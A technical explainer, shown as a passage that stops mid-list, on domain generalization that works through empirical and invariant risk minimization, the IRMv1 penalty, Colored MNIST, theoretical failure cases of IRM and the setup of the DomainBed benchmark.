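# Domain generalization methods versus empirical risk minimization: DomainBed and invariant risk minimization

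## Learning from several domains: empirical and invariant risk minimization

Domain generalization in machine learning means training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it predicts well on another source that supplied no training data. Each source, such as a hospital, a camera, a country or a drawing style, is called a *domain* or, in many papers, an "environment". The simplest approach is to pool all the examples and choose the model with the lowest average error, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Researchers have designed dozens of methods to beat ERM. The best known is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote that paper, soon ran a broad comparison of such methods. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), found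 that carefully implemented ERM was competitive with the specialised algorithms, including IRM. Interpreting that finding requires understanding why researchers expected ERM to fail and what IRM does differently.

### Cows, camels and domains

Suppose a neural network is trained to distinguish photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it could fit most of the training data by associating green with cows and beige with camels. This is a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report similar failures in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial recognition service labeled a picture of cows in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included "beach"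 and "seashore" and no animal. They also trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19% of the animals in new pictures from those locations and 41% at locations absent from training, although the species were the same.

Formally, a domain $e$ is a joint probability distribution over inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, give a medical case: the inputs are a patient's laboratory results and vital signs, the label is the true diagnosis, and the distribution shifts from one hospital to the next with the batches of chemicals in the laboratory, the local diet and the genetics of the population. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there,

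$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Domain generalization supplies labelled data from a few training domains and nothing from the test domain; in unsupervised domain adaptation, by contrast, unlabelled data from the test domain are available during training.

ERM minimizes the sum of the training risks, $\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f)$, with averages over the actual examples standing in for the expectations. If the domains contribute equally many examples, this is the same as minimizing the average error on the pooled data. The goal that Arjovsky and colleagues set is more demanding. They want a low *worst-domain risk*,

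$$R^{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every domain that might turn up and not only those in the training set.

According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021), a doctoral thesis that extends the IRM paper, an average weighted by the probability of each domain would make perfect sense if those probabilities were known. The objective uses a maximum instead because usually nobody can write the probabilities down, and the resulting integrals would often be intractable. However, one very noisy domain can dominate the maximum and hide differences between predictors in the other domains.

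This choice affects how one judges ERM. Arjovsky acknowledges in his thesis that ERM is essentially the best available procedure if the training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains, the aim is a low average error, and nothing else is known. He adds that ERM was not designed for test data from a new distribution. Its guarantees apply to many independent examples from one distribution, whereas domain generalization involves only a handful of training domains and a test domain that may lie well outside their range.

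No method can generalize to a new domain without some assumption that links the domains. Dwork and colleagues point out that if all the observed populations are identical and the new one differs sharply from them, there is little reason to expect anything learned from them to apply to it. IRM relies on the assumption that some features of the input, called *invariant features*, have the same relation to the label in every domain. The shape of a cow is an example. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, has a relation to the label that changes between domains.

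The training data may already contain the evidence needed to separate stable correlations from spurious ones. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs in strength. A learner given each picture's country could detect this difference. Pooling the pictures discards that information. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, discarded the same kind of information when they shuffled their writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

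Arjovsky points out a weakness, though, in using the cow example as an argument against ERM. Shape predicts "cow" perfectly and grass does so only 80% or 90% of the time, so with unlimited data ERM would rely on shape. ERM fails in this example because the data are finite and the networks are large enough to fit them in many ways. Showing that ERM can fail even with infinite data requires an example in which the spurious feature is the better predictor throughout training.

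### A regression with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues construct such a case with three variables. The first input $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, and the second input $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between domains, and $N_2$ has variance 1 in every domain. The two training domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ from a weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$, with squared error as the loss.

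Take the domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$. A rule that predicts $Y$ by $X_1$ alone misses by $N_Y$, so its mean squared error is 10. The second input can reduce this a great deal, because $X_2 - X_1 = N_Y + N_2$ is a lightly blurred view of the very noise that the first rule misses. The best guess of $N_Y$ from that difference is $\frac{10}{10+1}(X_2 - X_1)$, which gives

$$\hat{Y} = X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}(X_2 - X_1) = \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2.$$

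The remaining error is $\frac{1}{11}N_Y - \frac{10}{11}N_2$, and its mean square is $\frac{10}{121} + \frac{100}{121} = \frac{110}{121} \approx 0.91$. This is about one eleventh of the mean squared error from regression on the cause alone.

Now suppose a new domain breaks the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ by fixing $X_2$ at zero and leaves everything else unchanged. The two-input rule predicts $\frac{1}{11}X_1$, so its error is $\frac{10}{11}X_1 + N_Y$. Its mean squared error is $\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^2 \times 10 + 10 \approx 18.3$, while the rule that uses $X_1$ alone still has a mean squared error of 10. If the new domain fixes $X_2$ at a million instead, the two-input rule is off by roughly 900,000, and the error grows without limit as the fixed value increases. Only the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a finite worst-domain risk, provided the noise in $Y$ stays bounded.

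ERM does not find that rule. Pooling the two training domains in equal parts averages their variances to 15, which gives weights of $\frac{1}{16}$ and $\frac{15}{16}$. More data would only make the estimates of these weights more precise. Minimizing the larger of the two training errors, an obvious response to a worst-case goal, does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to ERM on a different mixture of the domains, and any such mixture leaves a weight of between $\frac{10}{11}$ and $\frac{20}{21}$ on $X_2$.

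Comparing the domains does show that $X_2$ is an unstable predictor. Regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ together gives them weights of $\frac{1}{11}$ and $\frac{10}{11}$ where the variance is 10, and $\frac{1}{21}$ and $\frac{20}{21}$ where it is 20. The coefficient from regression on $X_2$ alone also changes, from 0.952 to 0.976, while regression on $X_1$ alone gives exactly 1 in both domains.

### The invariance principle

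With two inputs one can run every regression and see which coefficients stay put. With images this is hopeless, since no fixed set of pixels is "the cow". IRM therefore looks for the stable quantity in a learned representation. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" covers regression here as well.) The principle is to find a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. As a constrained problem:

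$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The sum is the ERM objective. The constraint requires that retraining the classifier on any single training domain, with the representation held fixed, would not improve on $w$ in that domain. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this is equivalent to requiring that the expected label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$, be the same in all training domains for every feature value $h$ that occurs in them. A representation that keeps the background of the cow pictures violates the constraint, because the probability that a picture with grass shows a cow differs from country to country.

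Both the risk term and the invariance requirement are necessary. A representation that maps every image to the same constant is perfectly invariant as long as each class is equally common in every domain, but it is useless for classification, and the risk term rules it out.

### From the principle to IRMv1

Training a large network on this problem directly is impractical because each constraint contains its own optimization. Checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ is admissible requires finding the best classifier on top of it in every domain, and gradient descent changes $\Phi$ many thousands of times. IRMv1, the practical version, replaces this nested search with a single derivative. Arjovsky and colleagues derive it in several steps.

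*Invariant Risk Minimization* first turns the constraint into a penalty, a number that is zero when $w$ is optimal in domain $e$ and grows as $w$ departs from that optimum. The natural candidate is the squared distance between $w$ and the domain's own best classifier, but gradient descent cannot follow this penalty to the right answer. In the regression example, let the representation be the pair $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious input gets through, and let $w = (1, 0)$. The ideal value is $c = 0$. But for any tiny non-zero $c$, least squares undoes the shrinking by putting a weight of $\frac{10}{11}/c$ on the second feature, which is about 91 when $c = 0.01$. The penalty therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, then drops suddenly at $c = 0$.

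The remedy is to measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the optimum, without solving them. For least squares these are the normal equations, and the penalty becomes

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big] \right\|^2.$$

In the same example with $\sigma^2 = 10$ this works out at $100c^2$, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at $c = 0$.

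A loophole remains. If one halves every feature and doubles $w$, the predictions are unchanged but the penalty shrinks, and by repeating this one can push it towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. The way to close the loophole is to stop training $w$. Any invertible rescaling of the features can move from the classifier into the representation, so fixing $w$ at a non-zero value of one's choice loses nothing: the search is now for a representation on which that particular $w$ is optimal everywhere. For linear classifiers Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the fixed value can be the single number 1.0. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, put it compactly: a predictor of the form $w\,\varphi(x)$ with a scalar $w$ can absorb that scalar into $\varphi$ and become $1 \cdot \varphi(x)$. The representation is now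 the whole predictor, and the 1.0 is a dummy that exists only so that one can differentiate with respect to it. (The restriction to linear classifiers is a real one, and Kamath and colleagues went on to show that it can matter.)

The last step is to notice that the violation of the normal equations is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$. Written as a gradient it applies to other convex losses as well, and the result is IRMv1:

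$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \cdot \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient for each domain shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error there. If the gradient is zero, no small rescaling helps. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the penalty in similar terms, as the amount by which rescaling could improve the representation.

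The pooled ERM rule from the regression example, with weights $\frac{1}{16}$ and $\frac{15}{16}$, shows the penalty at work. Its gradient is about $+0.59$ in the domain with variance 10 and $-0.59$ in the domain with variance 20. One domain would gain from slightly smaller predictions and the other from slightly larger ones. In the pooled data the two cancel, which is why ERM stops there. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they cannot cancel. For a general rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ the gradient is zero when

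$$\big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big]\,\sigma^2 + b^2 = 0.$$

This can hold for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. The two remaining rules are to always predict zero, which gives errors of 20 and 40 in the two domains, and $\hat{Y} = X_1$, which gives errors of 10 and 20. Minimizing the risk term selects $\hat{Y} = X_1$ because its errors are lower.

The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy on the training domains and invariance across them. At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ERM. Dropping a strong spurious feature raises the training error substantially, so $\lambda$ must be large for the invariant rule to achieve the lower objective. In the example, the ERM rule has a total training error of about 1.9 and a total squared gradient of about 0.69, while $X_1$ alone has an error of 30 and no penalty. The objective is therefore lower for $X_1$ only when $\lambda$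 exceeds roughly 41.

Small random batches give a noisy estimate of the gradient, and squaring that estimate would overstate the gradient's size. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore draw two separate batches from the same domain and multiply their gradients, which gives the correct squared gradient on average.

### Colored MNIST

To run a test with images and a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a two-class task in which colour serves as $X_2$. They first gave each MNIST image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a random 25% of these labels and treated the resulting labels as correct. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, with exceptions for 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

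These proportions create the same problem as in the regression. Label noise limits any model that ignores colour to 75% accuracy in every domain, which a perfect digit classifier would reach. A model that uses only colour is 80% and 90% accurate in the two training domains but only 10% accurate at test. Minimizing training error should therefore favour colour, but a method that compares the training domains can detect that colour's accuracy differs between them.

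Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each objective and reported these average accuracies:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM's test accuracy was far below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM's training accuracy was nearly 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher, within about six points of a network trained on images with the colour removed. That network could not rely on colour, whereas IRM was given coloured digits and the domain each came from, with no indication that colour was unreliable.

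A simplified calculation by Kamath and colleagues suggests that the outcome does not depend on quirks of network training. They replace each image with two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, keep the same error rates, and solve the problem exactly for unlimited data. The ERM solution follows the colour bit whenever the two bits conflict, so it is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain. The IRM solution uses only the digit bit, and its loss is the same in the test domain as in training.

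Choe and colleagues reran the original experiment and obtained 66.2% for IRMv1. They also varied the gap in colour's reliability between the two training domains while holding its average at 80%. With no gap, the training data give no basis for distinguishing colour from shape, so no method could succeed. Once the gap reached five percentage points, IRMv1 beat chance at test, and its accuracy rose with the gap until it came close to the 70.6% that the same network reached on grey images. Their last experiment applied IRMv1 to sentences from film reviews. They ended most of the positive sentences with a full stop and most of the negative ones with an exclamation mark, then reversed the pattern at test. ERM scored 30.4% and IRMv1 61.4%, against 61.5% for a model trained on the unaltered sentences.

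## When invariant risk minimization fails

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a predictor's outputs would lower its error in a training domain, which is a weaker condition than IRM's. Using the weaker condition does no harm on Colored MNIST, but Kamath and colleagues changed the task's noise levels and produced a case in which the exact solution under that condition is worse than ERM.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

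Code the digit bit, the colour bit and the label of their two-bit Colored MNIST as +1 or −1. In the altered task the digit bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour bit disagrees 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% at test. The digit is now the better predictor throughout training, which ought to make colour easier to ignore. With half the squared error as the loss and unlimited data, the solutions have these losses:

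| Predictor | Training, colour noise 0.2 | Training, colour noise 0.25 | Test, colour noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| True IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar form behind IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 becomes the scalar form as the penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the solution smoothly away from ERM's and makes it rely more on colour.

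A little algebra shows why. Take a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, where $X_1$ is the digit bit and $X_2$ the colour bit. Let $a = 0.8$ be the correlation between digit and label, and let $b = 1 - 2\beta$ be the correlation between colour and label when the colour noise is $\beta$. Rescaling the outputs brings no gain when

$$(w_1^2 + w_2^2 - a w_1) + b\, w_2(2a w_1 - 1) = 0.$$

The left side is a straight-line function of $b$, and therefore of the colour noise. A straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so any predictor that meets the condition in two training domains meets it in all domains of this kind. Setting $w_2 = 0$ gives the digit-only rule, with $w_1 = 0.8$, and the useless rule that always outputs zero. But a predictor that uses colour, with $w_1 = 0.625$ and $w_2 \approx 0.331$, also satisfies the equation for every $b$, so adding more training domains of this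 kind would not rule it out. Its training loss is lower than that of the digit-only rule whenever the average colour noise is below about 0.29.

This predictor outputs 0.956 when both bits are +1 and 0.294 when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1. In the domain with colour noise 0.2, the expected labels for those inputs are 0.946 and 0.385. The predictor is slightly overconfident on the common combination and far too cautious on the rare one, but the two errors balance, so no overall rescaling improves it. The same happens in the other training domain, where the expected labels are 0.929 and 0.5. True IRM would let the classifier correct each output separately, and the corrections would differ between the domains, revealing the dependence on colour.

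The damage in this example is to the model's confidence. All three predictors base their choice of class on the digit bit, so all three remain 90% accurate after the reversal. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out for Kamath and colleagues that with squared error the extra solutions exist only if the digit noise is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The original Colored MNIST, with noise of 0.25, meets neither condition. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the altered noise levels, 100 times with random settings, IRMv1 lost its advantage but roughly tied with ERM. It fell behind more clearly in a network that processed shape and colour in separate branches, particularly when colour was the invariant feature.

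Replacing IRMv1 with true IRM would not prevent every failure. Kamath and colleagues also construct a task with two features, each with a fixed relation to the label. One feature equals zero, and so carries no information, in a share of cases that varies between domains. If it is rarely zero during training, IRM selects the predictor that uses it, because that predictor has the lower training loss. In a domain where the feature is nearly always zero, this predictor is hardly better than a constant. Its loss varies between domains, unlike that of the predictor using the other feature, yet both are invariant in IRM's sense because the expected label given the feature never changes.

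Sampling error is also a problem, because two finite samples almost never show exactly the same relation between a feature and the label, even if the underlying relation is identical. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the noise rates of three training domains by at most 0.005, and the only predictor that still met the scalar condition exactly was the constant zero. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ tolerated the shifts, but when $\lambda$ was large enough, the learned predictor abruptly became zero. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh the lower training error of spurious features but weak enough to allow for sampling noise, and nobody has a principled way to choose it without test data.

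### How many training domains are needed

In the two-bit family, any two distinct domains are enough to identify the invariant predictors, because colour is the only spurious feature. Real inputs may contain many more. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. They assume that the target is a linear function of hidden invariant variables plus noise, and that the learner observes $d$ numbers that mix these variables with spurious ones. If a linear representation keeps $r$ independent dimensions, invariance across the training domains implies invariance across all domains, provided that there are more than

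$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training domains and that they differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways. For 100 inputs and a representation of 10 dimensions, this means more than 100 domains. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called the requirement pessimistic, since two domains were often enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that this guarantee does not cover fewer domains, and that nothing in IRM's objective determines $r$. They get a sharper result by assuming a specific model of the data. Each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1. Given the label, its invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_c$, which is the same in every domain, and its spurious features (which they call "environmental") follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$, which depends on the domain.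 The learner receives some function of all these features and has unlimited data. Let $E$ be the number of training domains and $d_e$ the number of spurious dimensions. If the function is linear, then apart from degenerate cases, IRM's best solution is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$.

IRM can fail even in a small case with two training domains and two spurious features of unit variance, whose means are $(2, 1)y$ in one domain and $(1, 2)y$ in the other. Either feature alone can be identified as spurious because the strength of its relationship to the label $y$ differs between the domains. But the sum of the features has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both domains, so the optimal predictor based on the sum is the same in both, and IRM's invariance requirement does not rule it out.

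Suppose there is also one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, which gives 84% accuracy by itself. Adding the sum of the spurious features raises training accuracy to 99%, so IRM's risk term favours the combination. In a test domain with spurious mean $(-2, -1)$, the sum has mean $-3y$ and points to the wrong class. The combined predictor's accuracy falls to about 7%, while the invariant feature alone would still give 84%. A linear classifier trained with ERM learns the same combined predictor because the two training domains are symmetric, so IRM does no better than ERM here.

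A third training domain with spurious mean $(1, 0)$ would change the result. The sum would have mean $y$ there, and its best weight would be a third of that in the other two domains. No other combination of the spurious features looks the same in all three, so IRM would have to drop them. Each new domain removes one direction in this way, which is why the domains must outnumber the spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider that unlikely for complex data such as images, where they would expect far more spurious dimensions than domains. They also prove that with too few domains, a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and beat the invariant predictor in training, if those features are informative enough.

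These counts depend on dividing the input into invariant and spurious features. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) do not use this division in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They assume only that the domains are random draws from some population, and that the model class contains at least one model with a tolerable error, say below 30%, in every domain. They aim to find a model whose error is tolerable in nearly all the domains of that population.

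The number of training domains this takes depends on a quantity they call the *domain shattering dimension*. Fix an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. A set of domains is "shattered" if, however one splits it into two groups, some model in the class has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ in every domain of one group and above $\tau$ in every domain of the other. Success in some of these domains then implies nothing about the rest. The dimension $D$ is the size of the largest shattered set. With $n$ training domains, the share of the population in which the chosen model exceeds the threshold is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most of order

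$$\frac{D \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains nearly matches this upper bound, so the number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to $D$. For a fixed margin, $D$ is at most a constant multiple of the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's complexity that gives the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of a large neural network is very high, but $D$ can be far smaller if the domains resemble one another.

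The guarantee applies to an algorithm that picks the model with the lowest worst-case error across the training domains, not to IRM or pooled ERM. Pooling can fail because it minimizes the average error. Suppose one model has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the other half. Pooled ERM picks the second, whose average error is 0.25, although it is no better than guessing in half of the domains. In the earlier regression on a cause and an effect, minimizing the worst training error did not help because the test domain lay far outside the range of the training domains. Here the new domains come from the same population as the training domains, so the worst training error is informative about them.

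Two papers from September 2026 examine instead how many examples each domain must supply. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a requirement for pooled ERM that falls in proportion to $1/E$ as the number of domains $E$ rises, down to a fixed minimum. The bound behind this requirement cannot hold as generally as claimed. It allows each domain its own best classifier, yet implies that with enough data one pooled classifier will match all of them, which is impossible if two domains give opposite labels to the same inputs. The proof wrongly assumes that the pooled classifier's average training error is no higher than that of classifiers fitted to each domain separately. The companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), covers ERM with a penalty on model complexity and contains no result about IRM.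 Neither bound helps in choosing between IRM and ERM.

### Non-linear representations

Counting directions works for linear models, but a neural network can compute different functions in different regions of the input space. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to build a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not.

Suppose again that the spurious features have unit variance. In many dimensions nearly all the samples from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean, roughly $\sqrt{d_e}$. One can therefore draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ slightly above 1, around each cluster of training data and capture almost all of it. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the invariant features. Outside them, let it output everything, and let the classifier treat the result exactly as ERM would. The share of training data outside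 the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon - 1)^2)}{8}\right).$$

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this share is about three in a hundred trillion, so no realistic dataset would contain an example that distinguishes this predictor from the invariant one. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of the share, so it is practically zero.

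If a new domain's spurious mean is far from the training clusters, almost all its data falls outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM. In the example above, with three training domains and a new mean about 134 units from the centre of every cluster (each ball has a radius of about 39), the predictor uses ERM's rule on at least 99.98% of the test inputs. If the spurious features point strongly enough to the wrong class in the new domain, and ERM's classifier was reasonably good in each training domain, the error rate in this example exceeds 97%, compared with 50% for guessing when the classes are equally common. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM generalizes only to domains similar to its training domains, where ERM would also do reasonably well.

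The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and comes very close to the optimum of the penalized objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. The IRMv1 networks that ignored colour in Colored MNIST evidently learned something better. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize where the training data lie. Their own two-bit domains all contain the same four combinations of digit and colour, in different proportions. This complete overlap leaves no region where a predictor could follow a second rule. Which case is more realistic depends on the data. Scans from two hospitals with the same equipment may overlap a good deal, while photographs and pencil sketches may hardly overlap at all.

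### Where IRM has an advantage over ERM

The kind of shift matters as well as the number of domains. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples the two methods need under different shifts, using a version of IRM that keeps the gradient penalty below a small limit.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes between domains but the expected label for any given input does not. Sketches might be common in one domain and photographs in another, but a given picture of a cow is labeled "cow" in both. If every domain covers the same range of inputs and the model class contains the correct rule, ERM and IRM both converge on that rule. For large model classes, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy differs between the two methods only by a small constant, so neither has a clear advantage.

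ERM is at a disadvantage if a spurious feature is an effect of the label, like $X_2$ in the regression, or if a hidden third factor influences both the feature and the label. Ahuja and colleagues call these the anti-causal and confounded cases. ERM then keeps using the feature however much data it receives. IRM's solution comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal one, where $\epsilon$ now stands for the limit on the penalty, once the number of examples reaches the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. (After two readers found an error in the proof, Ahuja and colleagues corrected it and kept their main findings.)

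This result assumes many training domains, so it does not contradict the result for too few. The guarantee covers linear and polynomial models, and for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of training domains must grow in proportion to $n^p$. A quadratic relation in ten inputs requires on the order of a hundred domains, far more than the handful in standard benchmarks.

Experiments with far fewer domains still showed the predicted pattern. Ahuja and colleagues made several variants of Colored MNIST, each with two training domains and up to 60,000 examples. In the covariate-shift variant, they coloured the digits at random and then kept more of the images whose colour matched the label. Colour and label were as strongly correlated as in the original task, but the digit alone determined the label, and ERM and IRM performed about equally well. IRM did much better in the original,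 anti-causal task. It also had lower error in the confounded variant, where colour indicated whether the label had been flipped, but its 45% error was only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM. IRM also did better than ERM in a mixture of the anti-causal and confounded variants.

Many ordinary datasets may resemble the covariate-shift variant. Ahuja and colleagues note that images labelled by people may contain no anti-causal features, since the annotator chooses the label after looking at the image. If annotators in every domain would label a given image the same way, then under this theory IRM should have no systematic advantage on such data, even with many domains and unlimited examples.

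## DomainBed: how the comparison was run and what it found

In theory, IRM's advantage depends on the kind of shift and the number of training domains, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a collection of photographs meets the conditions. Published test results could not settle the question either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed about a hundred articles from a decade of research and found that the datasets, networks and tuning procedures differed between them. Some articles did not explain how the hyperparameters were chosen. These are the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or IRM's penalty weight $\lambda$. A researcher who tunes them on the test domain without saying so gets a better score, and readers may credit the algorithm with the improvement.

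DomainBed, software released by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, runs every algorithm under the same conditions. In their July 2020 preprint, they compared nine algorithms, training 45,900 networks. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks, and the results below come from it unless stated otherwise.

### Datasets and training

All seven datasets are image classification tasks:

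| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between colour and label, one of them reversed | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 existing photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 15,588 | 65 |
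| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife camera locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Each domain serves once as the hidden test domain while the others supply the training data, which makes 31 tests. For the five datasets other than the MNIST pair, every algorithm starts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Training then adjusts the whole network, using data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images). The MNIST datasets use a small network without augmentation.

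The usual version of Rotated MNIST creates every domain by rotating the same 1,000 digits, so a model trains on the same digits it is later tested on. DomainBed uses different digits for each domain.

For each algorithm and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew a new set of 20 random hyperparameter combinations. The search included settings that all the algorithms share, such as the learning rate. They ran the entire study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits. Many earlier papers repeated only the final training run, so their error bars left out the variation caused by the hyperparameter search.

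### The fourteen algorithms

The baseline, ERM, is plain training, and two of the other algorithms stay close to it. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, and Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, with their labels blended in the same proportion. MLDG uses meta-learning to train the model to adapt from one domain to another.

IRM and VREx train a predictor to work equally well across domains. VREx approximates IRM by penalizing differences between the training domains' average errors. MTL and ARM give the classifier a summary of the domain as an extra input. SagNet randomizes the style of an image while keeping its content, and RSC repeatedly discards the features that the network relies on most, so the network has to learn others.

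The remaining four, CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN, are designed to make the learned features similar across domains. DANN trains a second network to predict which domain an example came from, and trains the main network to produce features that make that prediction fail. C-DANN does the same within each class. MMD and CORAL add a statistical distance between the domains' features to the training loss.

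CORAL, short for "correlation alignment", had the highest average accuracy in DomainBed. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed it for unsupervised domain adaptation. It compares covariance matrices, which record how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For two domains with covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ over $d$ features, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\| C_1 - C_2 \|_F^2,$$

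where the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean that one squares the differences between matching entries and adds them up. A network could bring this loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point, so CORAL always combines it with the ordinary classification loss. On a set of office objects photographed in three settings, Sun and Saenko raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. DomainBed provides no unlabelled images from the test domain, so its version matches the training domains with one another, and it matches the features' means as well as their covariances.

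CORAL therefore differs from IRM, which requires only the relation between features and label to be stable across domains. CORAL requires the features themselves to have a similar distribution in every domain, and it compares those distributions without using the labels.

### Three rules for model selection

After 20 training runs, researchers have to choose which model to keep. In ordinary machine learning, they set aside some examples and pick the model that does best on them. Domain generalization has no examples from the test domain to set aside, so any selection rule depends on an assumption about how that domain relates to the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a selection rule, and that its designers should supply one. IRM, for example, had no rule for choosing $\lambda$.

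DomainBed reserves a fifth of each domain for model selection and applies three rules. Suppose the sketches in PACS are the hidden domain:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on the reserved art, cartoons and photos. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
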